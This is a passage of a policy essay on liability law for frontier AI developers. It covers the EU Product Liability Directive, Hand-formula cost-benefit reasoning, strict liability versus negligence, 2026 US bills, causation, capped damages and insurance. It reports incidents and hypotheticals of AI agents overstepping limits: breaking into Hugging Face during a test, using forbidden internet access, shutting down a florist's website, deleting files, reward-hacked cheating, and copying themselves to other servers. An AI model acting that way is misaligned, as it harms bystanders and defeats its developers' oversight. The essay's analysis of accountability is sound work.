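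This checklist is useful, but it doesn't specify how much care is required. The standard depends mainly on the words "reasonable" and "appropriate", and the bill assigns no weight to any factor. Following the state of the art would count in a developer's favour but wouldn't prove that it had taken enough care. Most of the factors also concern the company's conduct, so the bill is closer to negligence than its title suggests. Choi observed the same drift in American product liability, where courts began with a strict rule but have returned, for most products, to asking what was reasonable. An American statute that simply declared AI models to be products might therefore still leave a claimant arguing about reasonable care.

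### The European test

Under Article 7 of the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people may rightly expect or than the law demands. A claimant does not have to describe a better design. Judges weigh all the circumstances, and the directive lists several that are meant to address software.

One factor in judging whether a product is defective under the EU's Product Liability Directive is the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. A robot vacuum cleaner, for instance, might learn a route that takes it along the top of the stairs. Most language models do not learn this way, because their parameters stay fixed until the developer retrains them, although an agent may keep notes from one task to the next. The directive's preamble goes further and provides that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop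 unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. Read broadly, this would cover nearly every AI agent on sale. A developer would answer that the sentence belongs to a passage about learning after sale, and that a preamble can guide judges but cannot create liability on its own. That is a fair argument, and the EU's Court of Justice will probably have to settle it.

Judges also take account of safety requirements in other laws, including cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. The Cyber Resilience Act will set such requirements for software from December 2027. For example, it will forbid a manufacturer to sell a baby monitor with a known, exploitable vulnerability, and a family harmed by one will be able to rely on the breach. No comparable list exists for how a model may behave. A court could conclude from the AI Act's duties on serious risks that a developer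 needed a process for managing risk, but it would find little there about what an agent may do to someone else's data.

The third concerns updates. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. The directive removes this defence if the product is unsafe because it lacks a safety update that was within the manufacturer's control to supply. The manufacturer is not responsible if a customer fails to install an available update. If a manufacturer keeps control of the product after sale, judges assess the product's safety as of the moment the manufacturer gave up that control, rather than when the product reached the market. A developer that runs a model on its own servers may keep control until it withdraws the model, so it could not defend itself by saying that people expected less safety when the model came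 out.

An update rule fits misbehaviour less well, because the developer has no patch to send and can only add controls outside the model or withdraw it. The directive also provides that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the release of Mythos 5.1 did not by itself make Mythos 5 defective. A developer is in a weaker position if it has measured how often the old model misbehaves and keeps selling it unchanged, because a court can consider what the developer knew.

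A warning would not be enough either. According to the preamble, information supplied with a product cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. This matters for bystanders whose files an agent deletes, because they will not have read its safety assessment.

Suppose the shop's agent had deleted a family's photographs from the shared server to free some memory. A court would probably find the agent defective, since nobody would accept that from a human technician either. It is harder to say what people are entitled to expect if an agent deletes photographs after misreading an ambiguous request from their owner. Either way, the family could argue from the agent's behaviour without explaining the training that produced it, so the European test suits case C better than the American one does. The florist gains nothing from this, because the directive does not compensate for lost trade or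 for data used for work. Case D also mostly falls outside the directive. A manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed a product on the market nor put it into service, and a company testing a research model in a Californian laboratory has done neither in Europe.

### What a precaution is worth

In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank. The man who should have been on board had been ashore for 21 hours. Three years later, Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether it was careless to leave the barge unattended. Under his test, an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). He held that the barge should have had someone aboard during working hours.

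Economists have since refined this Hand formula, because few precautions remove a risk entirely. A precaution is due if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents:

B < (risk without the precaution − risk with it) × L

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and protects against a loss of $500 million. It is required only if it cuts the yearly risk of that loss by at least 0.4 percentage points ($2 million divided by $500 million). If it cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5%, it prevents $2.5 million a year in expected losses, and a company that does without it is careless. If it cuts the risk only to 0.8%, it prevents $1 million a year, and the company may reasonably do without it.

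Now suppose that nobody can reliably estimate how much the safeguard lowers the risk. One expert testifies that it lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points, which would prevent $250,000 in expected harm a year, an eighth of the safeguard's price. Another says 2 points, which would prevent $10 million a year, five times its price. The claimant must show that the company was more likely than not careless, so she loses if the court cannot choose between the experts. A company that foresees this has a reason not to spend the $2 million on the safeguard, and less reason to pay for research that might settle the question.

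Test results help only in part. In Anthropic's exercise, the share of harmful runs fell from 80% with Mythos 5 to 30% with Mythos 5.1, a reduction of 62.5%. If the real-world risk fell by the same proportion, which is a generous assumption, a developer would be required to make a $2 million improvement of that kind wherever the yearly risk of the $500 million loss started at 0.64% or more. Nobody knows whether that risk started at 6% or 0.006%, and a handful of much smaller incidents is a poor basis for estimating it.

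This matters less for cheap precautions. If running an existing monitor on internal tests costs $50,000 a year, the formula requires it against the same $500 million loss as long as it cuts the yearly risk by one chance in ten thousand. Experts who disagree about almost everything else could accept that it does. Most of the failures in case D involve cheap precautions like this one. The formula is least useful for expensive decisions, such as whether to postpone a release. If a three-month delay costs a developer $1 billion, the formula can never require it to prevent a $500 million loss, even if the delay would remove the risk completely. But if the possible loss is $100 billion, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify the same delay. Whether the developer was careless then depends almost entirely on someone's guess about how large the loss could be.

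Judges and juries rarely do these calculations. They ask what a reasonable company would have done, and they may find a developer careless on evidence that would not satisfy an economist. But they need some reason to think the precaution would have been worth taking, and there is little reason to think so for precautions that involve a model's inner workings.

### From uncertainty to strict liability

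Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI, draws the conclusion that courts should stop asking the question. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, written in 2024, argued for strict liability in steps that run roughly as follows:

1. A company that does not pay for the harm it causes will take more risk than it should.
2. Under negligence, a developer pays only if the claimant can identify an established precaution that it skipped and that would have prevented the injury.
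3. Making AI safe is an unsolved technical problem, so a developer can take every established precaution and still leave a great deal of risk.
4. Courts seldom ask whether the activity itself was worth the risk. After a road accident they ask whether the driver was speeding, not whether she needed such a large car.
5. Frontier developers know more about their models than courts or regulators do, so they are best placed to judge the risk that remains.

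If developers have to pay for harm however careful they were, they will weigh the remaining risk against their own profits, and may hold a model back until someone finds better safeguards. No court has to work out whether the $2 million safeguard cut the risk by 0.05 points or 2 points. The developer is liable for the whole $500 million, so it has a strong reason to estimate the reduction as well as it can. American law already applies this rule to a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, that are uncommon and endanger other people even when everyone is careful. Training a frontier model is also uncommon, though using AI no longer is, and Weil would apply the rule to those who develop such models.

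The second premise looks weaker than it did in 2024. In Weil's example, a developer does all the standard testing, but a user still tricks its model into running a scam. In the 2026 incidents, however, companies skipped ordinary precautions that a claimant could easily name. The premise still holds for an agent like the shop's, which may do harm even when everyone follows the usual practice.

Choi disputes the fifth, that strict liability is supposed to make the party with the best information use it. He argues that if developers do not know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability only penalizes them for developing AI. He adds that people who think AI is not ready for release should still prefer strict liability because it has this effect. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Developers plainly knew how to isolate a test. They did not know why their models reasoned as they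 did, though they knew much more about it than anyone else.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a second model bill, which turns Weil's conclusion into a narrower rule. A frontier developer would be strictly liable only for catastrophe, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. The institute adds the argument that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the developer holds the records of design, training and safety decisions. The bill would also bar a developer from arguing that the model acted on its own.

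None of the incidents at Hugging Face, AISI or Anthropic would have come near these thresholds, and neither would the florist's claim. Restricting the rule to catastrophes protects developers from many small claims, but it also applies strict liability where it is least likely to deter. Weil acknowledged that if a model kills a million people, the compensation will bankrupt its developer and exhaust any insurance, so further deaths will cost the company nothing more.

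Weil's answer is punitive damages for near misses. When a model does modest harm but could easily have caused a disaster, the court would charge the developer for the risk of that disaster as well as for the harm. Suppose insurers can cover at most $10 billion for any one event. If there are a thousand near misses for every catastrophe, charging up to $10 billion for each would make developers take account of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. If there are only ten, the charges would total at most $100 billion. Weil concedes that the scheme fails if warnings are rare. The scheme also brings back the difficulty that strict liability was meant to avoid, because a jury setting punitive damages for the Hugging Face break-in would need to know how likely such an episode was to become a catastrophe, and how large a one.

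### The defence of negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale professor Ketan Ramakrishnan gives negligence the central role and proposes to repair it. Much of the argument is that negligence is more sensitive than competing liability standards to benefits that developers cannot charge for.

Suppose a model earns its developer $10 million and gives other people another $30 million in benefits that nobody pays for, such as published research. Even with every reasonable precaution, it does $15 million of harm. Society is $25 million better off with the model, but under strict liability the developer would lose $5 million by releasing it, so it would not. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing for the harm and would release the model. Without the $30 million in unpaid benefits, the model would do more harm than good. Strict liability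 would still keep it off the market, but under negligence the developer would release it and the victims would bear the $15 million.

Weil answers the charge of stifling innovation by arguing that if the benefits exceed the risks, developers and their customers will be willing to pay for both. That argument holds for the $10 million but not for the $30 million. Nobody has good figures for either the unpaid benefits or the remaining harm of frontier models, so the choice between the two rules depends partly on which mistake one would rather make.

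Ramakrishnan defends negligence with qualifications, because in its ordinary form it would fail many victims of misbehaving models. The first change would be to borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability. Under that doctrine, if a new car's brakes fail on the way home from the showroom, a jury may infer that the car was defective even though nobody can find the fault. Ramakrishnan would let juries infer carelessness in the same way. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety people may legitimately expect, the claimant could go to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. This would differ from strict liability because the jury could still decide that the developer had been careful.

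The second change would extend the duty of care to financial or emotional harm caused when a developer's model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. This would remove much of the obstacle that the economic loss rule creates for a company like Hugging Face.

These changes would help the florist a great deal. A human technician who shut down a neighbour's website to free some memory would have committed a wrong, and possibly a crime, so the florist could reach a jury and claim her lost Valentine's trade. The changes would do less for the pensioners in case B, because the model wrote emails for someone who claimed to be a novelist, and a human ghostwriter fooled by the same story would have committed no crime. In many cases between these two, a model does something clumsy that has no close human equivalent, and judges would have to decide how close the equivalent must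 be.

There is also disagreement about which version of negligence should apply. The usual standard is what a reasonable company would do, which presumes some agreement about good practice. Choi thinks that AI may lack such agreement and suggests the standard that courts use for doctors, who are liable only if they depart from an established custom of their profession. Developers could then follow different schools of thought, but would still be liable for practices that no school defends. The danger is that a few competitors racing each other would set the custom. In 1932, Hand held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working weather radios, although hardly any tugs carried them, because a whole trade may be less careful than it should be. With so few frontier developers, it seems safer to let courts judge the industry's customs in the same way.

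Ramakrishnan's most serious criticism, which applies to every kind of lawsuit, is that the prospect of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate unfamiliar risks or disclose what they find, though everyone else depends on them to do both. OpenAI's admission that one of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in May would help a claimant in court, whereas a company that had never looked would have had nothing to admit. Strict liability weakens that reason slightly, because the developer's liability no longer depends on what it knew, but evidence that its model caused the loss would still be expensive. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and that regulators or independent experts must check developers' work beforehand.

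### The American proposals of 2026

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks consider existing liability law more effective than new rules. She also reports that legal experts doubted it was strong enough and that there are few precedents on how careful developers must be. Without decided cases, a negligence standard gives developers little guidance, and several members of Congress have proposed to fill that gap.

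Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act at the end of September. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Hawley described it as making AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is hard to prove because it normally means that someone saw a serious risk and took it anyway. A claimant against OpenAI would need to show that people there understood the danger and went ahead. The bill's test for developers appears easier for a claimant to meet. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes liability for a developer that knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable safeguards against it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, likewise describes a failure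 to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills.

This test is effectively a negligence standard. Every frontier developer measures how well its models hack, so the second half of the test would rarely be disputed, and cases would depend on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. That is acceptable in a civil suit, but the bill would also impose criminal penalties, and Murphy has spoken of prison for executives. American law rarely imprisons people for ordinary carelessness, and it would be harsh to start in a field where experts cannot agree on what care requires.

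Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, a discussion draft from October, is a strict liability bill. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it aims to make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that their agents cause. The florist and Hugging Face are both such third parties. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm proposed a compromise to Hawley's subcommittee. He would let victims of an agent's cyberattack sue for their losses under the federal hacking statute but reserve strict liability for serious injury or death, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

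Other proposals would impose a general duty of care. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March that would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators had a duty of care in their own draft by September. Courts normally read a duty to prevent foreseeable harm as requiring only reasonable efforts, and someone would still have to define which efforts are reasonable.

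| Proposal | Harm or conduct covered | When the developer is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Hacking by AI agents | It took no reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack |
| CLAIM Act draft | Harm caused by a developer's agents | Even if it took reasonable care |
| Ohm's proposal | Serious injury or death linked to an AI cyberattack | Even if it took reasonable care |
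| Trump America AI Act draft | Foreseeable harm | It breached a duty of care |
| Future of Life Institute, catastrophe bill | Catastrophic harm | Even if it took reasonable care |
| Future of Life Institute, product bill | Harm from a defective frontier model | A court finds the model defective |

Sam Altman's suggested framework, like Hawley and Murphy's bill, is about hacking. Limiting it to companies whose models can hack unaided leaves open whether those companies would pay for every attack or only for those that reasonable care would have prevented. That choice would matter far more to a victim than the limit itself.

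The SAFE AI Act would instead require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The announcement mentions no new right for victims to sue, though the Act would leave states free to adopt stronger protections. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline in November, and a discussion draft was out by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

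Even so, the Act could change private lawsuits. Choi explains that American courts may treat breaking a safety statute as proof of carelessness in itself, as when a driver runs a red light. Normally the statute must have been meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed. A developer's failure to file an incident report would therefore not help the florist's case, because the missing report did not shut down her site. If the developer had ignored a safeguard on agents that federal law required, her case would be much stronger, and she would not need an expert to quantify the risk.

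## Proving cause, dividing the loss and paying for it

Even if the florist proved that the developer was careless or that its agent was defective, she would still have to show that the agent caused her loss and answer the argument that someone else should pay for it. If she won, the defendant might not be able to afford the damages.

### Tracing harm to a model

The florist may not know that an agent was involved, whereas a software customer at least knows which programs she installed. The florist sees that her website has gone down. The hosting company's records show that someone using the shop's account stopped her program, and only the shop knows that an agent did it.

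The pensioners in case B are worse off, because a fraudulent email looks much the same whoever wrote it. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI played a part, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung pointed out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). Even professionals can struggle to trace an attack, and Hugging Face did not know at first whose models had broken in.

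A claimant who has found the right developer and sues for negligence must show that the missing precaution would have prevented or reduced the harm. This is fairly easy for the monitors OpenAI had left off, because OpenAI itself says they would have raised the alarm before the breach. It is harder for changes to a model's training, because they only alter how often the model misbehaves.

American and English courts ask whether a precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 80 of every 100 runs, and a safeguard would have cut that to 30, the same drop Anthropic measured between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. The safeguard would have prevented 50 of the 80 harmful runs, or 62.5%, so the claimant would succeed. If the safeguard would have cut the number only to 50, it would have prevented 30 of the 80, and every claimant would lose, although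 the safeguard would have spared 37.5% of them.

Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to argue about precautions, but she must still prove that the defect caused the damage. The European Union's Product Liability Directive keeps that burden on her but eases it in several ways.

The first is access to evidence. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. According to the preamble, the evidence includes documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or sorting what it holds. The court can also require evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which could stop a developer from simply handing a family ten million lines of logs.

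The court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect.

The most important rule for AI applies when a case is so complex that, even after disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its link to the damage. If she shows that either is likely, the court must presume it. The preamble mentions machine learning, and cases where proof would require the claimant to explain the inner workings of an AI system. She does not have to explain why the system makes her case difficult. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

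How much this helps will depend on the country. Where courts normally demand a high degree of probability, the "likely" standard makes claims significantly easier to prove. It may change little in Ireland, where a claimant already wins if her account is more likely than not. The presumptions also don't help anyone who cannot identify the developer. The directive partly allows for that by starting the three-year limit for suing only when the injured person knows, or should know, whom to sue, but the right to sue normally expires after ten years regardless.

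### Logs in place of source code

Source code is good evidence because it is complete and does not change. An expert can open the version the victim was using, point to the missing check, and demonstrate the attack in front of the judge. The nearest equivalents for a frontier model are its logs, which record what it received, wrote and did, and its training records, which include the data, the behaviour that training rewarded and the test results.

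Logs may be better evidence of what happened than code, which shows what a program could do. A log can show that the shop's agent listed the programs on the server, found that the florist's was using the most memory, and stopped it at 14:02. That is nearly everything the florist needs to prove causation.

Logs are much less reliable as evidence of why the model did it. They may contain the model's written reasoning, but a court should be as wary of that reasoning as Anthropic now is. Training records are more promising, and a claimant could cite a finding like OpenAI's, that training had rewarded cheating, as evidence of a defect. But if Anthropic could not trace Mythos 5's behaviour to a single cause, an expert the florist hired for a few weeks would be unlikely to do better.

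The best substitute for reading the code is probably to run the model again. If the developer has kept the exact version, it can restart the agent from just before the harm and count how often the harm recurs, with and without a given safeguard. Anthropic has done much the same in its own investigations. It is unclear whether a European court could order this, because the directive's disclosure rule covers evidence the defendant already has, and a rerun is a new experiment. If courts read the rule narrowly, developers can run such tests for their own defence but claimants cannot.

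All of this depends on someone having kept the records. A developer that hosts its model can keep them, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't see what happens on other people's machines, so any logs belong to whoever ran the model. Under the directive's preamble, a court presumes a defect if the law requires a product to keep logs and the product has no means of doing so. Legislators could therefore help later claimants by requiring logs from agents that act on other people's systems. The main drawback would be less privacy, since the logs would hold customers' messages and files.

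### Developer, deployer and user

Several companies may have helped build an AI system that causes harm. Suppose a small firm built the shop's agent on a frontier developer's model, and the agent deletes a family's photographs, which cost €9,000 to recover. Under the directive, the firm is the manufacturer of the agent and the developer is the manufacturer of a component. If both are liable, the family can claim the whole €9,000 from either, and whichever pays can try to recover a share from the other. If the small firm is bankrupt, the developer bears the loss instead of the family.

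As a component maker, however, the developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of the company that made it. This defence would be strong if the small firm had removed a step that asked for permission before deleting files, but weak if the model had deleted files despite an instruction to ask first. Many real cases will be less clear, because a model's behaviour depends on both its training and the software around it.

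The shop only used the agent, so unless it substantially modified the product, the directive does not treat it as a manufacturer, and the family would have to sue it under ordinary national law, perhaps for giving the agent more access than it needed. Carelessness by the shop would not reduce what the developer owes the family, but carelessness by the family could, for instance if they had told the agent to clear out old files and approved the list without reading it.

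Software companies normally settle such questions by contract. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on California's plans for frontier AI in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, would give developers, users and the companies between them wide latitude to do the same, except for harm to third parties. The florist, the pensioners and Hugging Face never had a chance to negotiate a lower price or a safer product in return for accepting the risk.

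Contracts still decide which company bears the loss after the victim has been compensated. To protect small software firms that sell components to large manufacturers, the directive allows the manufacturer to waive its right to recover from the small firm. With frontier models, the component's seller is usually the larger company. A small firm that builds agents buys its model from one of the richest companies in the world, largely on that company's terms, and could end up paying for a fault it had no means of inspecting the model for.

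Case B also involves a criminal, and American courts tend not to hold a manufacturer liable when a third party misused its product in a way nobody could have foreseen. Frontier developers have warned about misuse so often that they would struggle to call fraud unforeseeable, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect many courts to hear such claims. They also expect states to disagree, as states have over whether gun makers should pay for shootings. Some proposed safe harbours would block these claims altogether. In Europe, a fraudster's involvement does not reduce what the maker of a defective model owes.

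### Losses that the directive leaves out

The European rules on proof are generous, but few of the victims in these cases could use them. The pensioners could not, because their loss was purely financial. If the fraud left one of them with medically recognised depression, the directive would cover that injury and resulting costs such as therapy, but probably not the stolen savings, because the depression did not cause that loss.

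A claimant can recover financial losses only if they result from damage that the directive covers. If a defective heating agent bursts a pipe in the florist's flat, she can claim for the ruined carpet and for the hotel she has to stay in. She can claim nothing if another agent shuts down her website, even if that costs her ten times as much. More oddly, a freelance translator who uses one laptop for both films and work could claim for the laptop if an agent destroyed it, but not for the translations on it.

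Hugging Face falls outside the directive both because it is a company and because it was harmed mainly by a model that had never been on the market. If the agents had copied individual members' private data, those members could not use the directive either, because it covers destroyed or corrupted data but leaves leaks to data protection law.

Businesses must therefore rely on national law, which varies widely. French negligence law has no general rule against recovering purely financial losses, whereas German law is much more restrictive. A company hacked by an AI agent could have a good claim in one EU country and almost none in a neighbouring one, even though the directive harmonises consumers' rights in both.

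### Damages that could ruin a developer

Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, argues that the obvious reform, letting businesses recover their financial losses, could bankrupt companies for simple oversights. Musser also argues that most proposals focus on when a maker is liable and neglect how much it should pay.

Musser gives three reasons why software is unusually exposed. Every customer receives the same code, so a flaw can hurt all of them at once, as when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of devices. The losses also spread to people who never used the product, including passengers whose flights were grounded by the update. Finally, a few companies dominate many software markets. CrowdStrike has about 20% of its market, and its bankruptcy would leave customers with fewer defences against hackers.

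In *Strauss v. Belle Realty*, a tenant fell on the stairs during a New York blackout and sued the electricity company, Con Edison. The court feared unlimited liability, so it held that Con Edison owed a duty only to its customers and dismissed the claim. The landlord, who paid for the electricity, could have sued if the blackout had injured him.

Frontier developers share two of Musser's three problems almost exactly. Only a few companies make these models, and the harm can easily spread to strangers. The third problem, simultaneous failure, is less certain. CrowdStrike's update reached millions of machines at once, but a model that misbehaves once in a million tasks causes scattered incidents, so its developer has time to respond after the first few. The failures would coincide if something triggered the same behaviour everywhere, such as a malicious instruction on a popular website or a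 bad update to a hosted model.

The simplest remedy is a cap. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission proposed one in 2020, at 15% of a software maker's annual revenue, but left it unclear whether that meant 15% for each claimant or in total. Musser calculates that if 425 large companies could each claim up to 15%, the maker could owe 6,375% of its annual revenue. If 15% is the total, the first few victims to win in court take all of it, so victims have a reason to sue as fast as possible. In Europe, the directive forbids member states to limit liability to the injured person, so claims under it cannot be capped.

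Musser prefers a single compulsory class action. A company facing ruinous claims could ask the court to bring all the victims together and divide a fixed fund among them, so that large businesses could not leave the group and collect first. He suggests setting the fund as a percentage of the company's annual profits. That may work for an established software maker, but a frontier developer that spends more than it earns has no profits, so the fund would be empty. A percentage of revenue would suit this industry better.

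He also considers the rule from the blackout case, that only a company's own customers can sue it. He calls the rule crude but thinks it may be worth adopting for software, partly because it would protect open-source developers. It would be a poor choice for frontier models, because the florist, the pensioners and Hugging Face could not sue, while customers, who could have protected themselves by contract, still could.

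### Harm larger than the company can pay

The opposite worry is that a developer will take too little care because it could never pay for the worst outcomes. Suppose a firm worth $20 billion has a model that might cause a $100 billion loss, and a precaution would cut the chance of that loss by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $100 million to society (0.1% of $100 billion). But the firm cannot lose more than $20 billion, so the precaution is worth only $20 million to the firm. If it costs $50 million, a firm that only maximizes profit will skip it, even under strict liability and with every victim certain to win in court.

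Losses of that size have happened. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, which Lawfare uses as a comparison for an AI attack on infrastructure.

A cap makes this problem worse. If the same firm has annual revenue of $10 billion and the law limits its liability to 15% of that, it can lose at most $1.5 billion, and the precaution is worth just $1.5 million to it. Any limit low enough to keep a developer in business after a disaster also removes most of its financial reason to prevent one. Legislators may still want a cap, but they would then need another tool, such as binding safety rules, to deal with the largest risks.

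How soon a developer would run out of money is disputed. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tested whether the leading companies could pay a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using 2025 figures, he thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would very likely be able to pay, but that many smaller developers would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising money if the disaster did not frighten their investors away.

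Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay is not the main problem. He puts more weight on the race for market share, overconfident founders, and the fact that competitors benefit from any safety research a company pays for. His intuition is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He may be right, but he chose $20 billion because insurers could cover it, and a disaster could cost far more. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and even Alphabet could pay only a fraction of that.

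One remedy, described on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), is to make the rest of the industry pay what a bankrupt developer cannot. This would give AI companies a reason to monitor each other. In the example above, suppose that five firms, each worth $20 billion, share the $100 billion loss. The precaution is still worth $20 million to each firm, but all five gain from it, so together they have reason to spend up to $100 million on it. Four of them could press the fifth to take the precaution, or help pay for it. But a reckless developer could ruin a careful rival, and one disaster might bankrupt the entire industry.

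The Price-Anderson Act created a version of this for American nuclear power. Reactor operators buy as much insurance as they can get, and after an accident at any reactor, all of them pay an extra premium. The government covers the rest. Musser doubts this could work for software, because the industry is too varied to share premiums sensibly. That objection is much weaker for frontier AI, because there are only a few developers and their products are broadly similar.

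Weil's punitive damages for near misses would instead collect the money before the disaster. In an example from the Institute for Law & AI, a system harms 100 people in a study, at a cost of $100,000 each, and the court finds that using it carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from that risk was $2 billion, so each of the 100 could receive an additional $20 million. A $20 billion firm could pay that total, but not $1 trillion. If the court put the risk at 0.02%, the punitive damages would fall to $200 million.

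### What insurers could add

Insurance can pay victims faster than a lawsuit, and insurers sometimes make their customers safer. But a company may take less care once someone else covers its losses.

Many businesses already buy cyber insurance. Woods (2024), in *Software Liability and Insurance*, proposes that their insurers should pay first and then sue the software maker in the customer's place, a right called subrogation. Insurers rarely do this now. One insurer sued the software company Accellion for about $2.4 million after a ransomware attack exploited its software. Accellion replied that its contract limited its liability to the roughly $42,000 the customer had paid in fees, and the parties settled without payment. Many software contracts waive the insurer's right to sue. Woods, who works for the cyber insurer Coalition, would make such waivers void and stop courts from reducing a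 maker's damages because the victim had insurance.

This would suit victims of misbehaving models fairly well. Hugging Face had not agreed to a waiver or a limit on liability with OpenAI, so an insurer that paid for its losses would not face contract terms like those Accellion relied on. The insurer would still face the economic loss rule, because an insurer that takes over a claim gets no better rights than the victim had. The European directive also lets insurers take over claims, but only those of people the directive protects, so it offers little to insurers of businesses.

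Insurers could also supply evidence that individual victims lack. Suppose their records show that companies using a certain product suffer three times as many incidents as similar companies without it. Two-thirds of the users' incidents would then be in excess of the normal rate, so one could argue that the maker should bear two-thirds of the cost. Woods warns that this inference would be naive, since companies that choose the product may be careless in other ways. The method would be harder still to apply to AI models, because developers replace them every few months. An insurer may have only just collected enough claims about a model when it leaves the market.

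On the developer's side, Trout thinks insurers could do the most good with large accidents that harm people who aren't customers, where market pressure is weakest. In one of his examples, published in December 2025, a model under test copies itself to other servers and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone stops it. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, though they did less damage.

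Developers already have some cover for smaller mishaps, but Trout reports that standard policies exclude the failure of critical infrastructure and pay too little for a catastrophe. He would require the few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover each for specified catastrophes, and would bar them from buying it from their own subsidiaries, as large companies often do. Insurers told him that they might charge 6% to 10% of the sum insured for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and that above $500 million there might be no sellers. Even at those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout proposes that the developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to offer the cover jointly.

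The nuclear record gives this plan some support. The specialist insurer for American reactors employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. But it understands reactors far better than anyone understands frontier models, and Trout concedes that insurers have handled unforeseen dangers badly, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. An AI insurer could at least require simple precautions, such as isolating hacking tests from the internet, just as cyber insurers now require a second login step. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in whether the government makes developers buy insurance, although his employer did not fund the research.

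The type of liability also affects the insurer's incentives. Under negligence, an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer modest safety standards, because new safety research could raise the standard that courts expect all its customers to meet. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for harm whether or not its customers met that standard, so it benefits from any reduction in harm.

Weil and Arnold raise a more basic problem. A developer has no reason to insure against harm it does not expect to pay for, and requiring it to buy insurance anyway would not help much, because the premiums would not track the risk. Insurance therefore has the same gaps as the liability law behind it. An insurer covering only claims under the European directive would charge a developer more if its agents were likely to injure consumers or delete their photographs, but not if they were likely to shut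 down florists' websites or break into other companies' servers.

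## Safe harbours for developers who follow approved practice

A developer that cannot insure against a large claim may ask legislators to block the claim instead. A liability safe harbour fully or partly blocks such claims against companies that follow approved practices. Researcher protection, which shields people who test systems in good faith, has a different purpose. In its 2023 strategy, the White House promised software makers a safe harbour, and AI companies and their allies have since sought several for frontier models. These proposals vary widely in how much they would protect developers and what they would require in return.

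### Immunity, defences and presumptions

Suppose patients' records leak through a flaw in a hospital's software, and the patients sue the software's maker, which had followed every practice on an official list.

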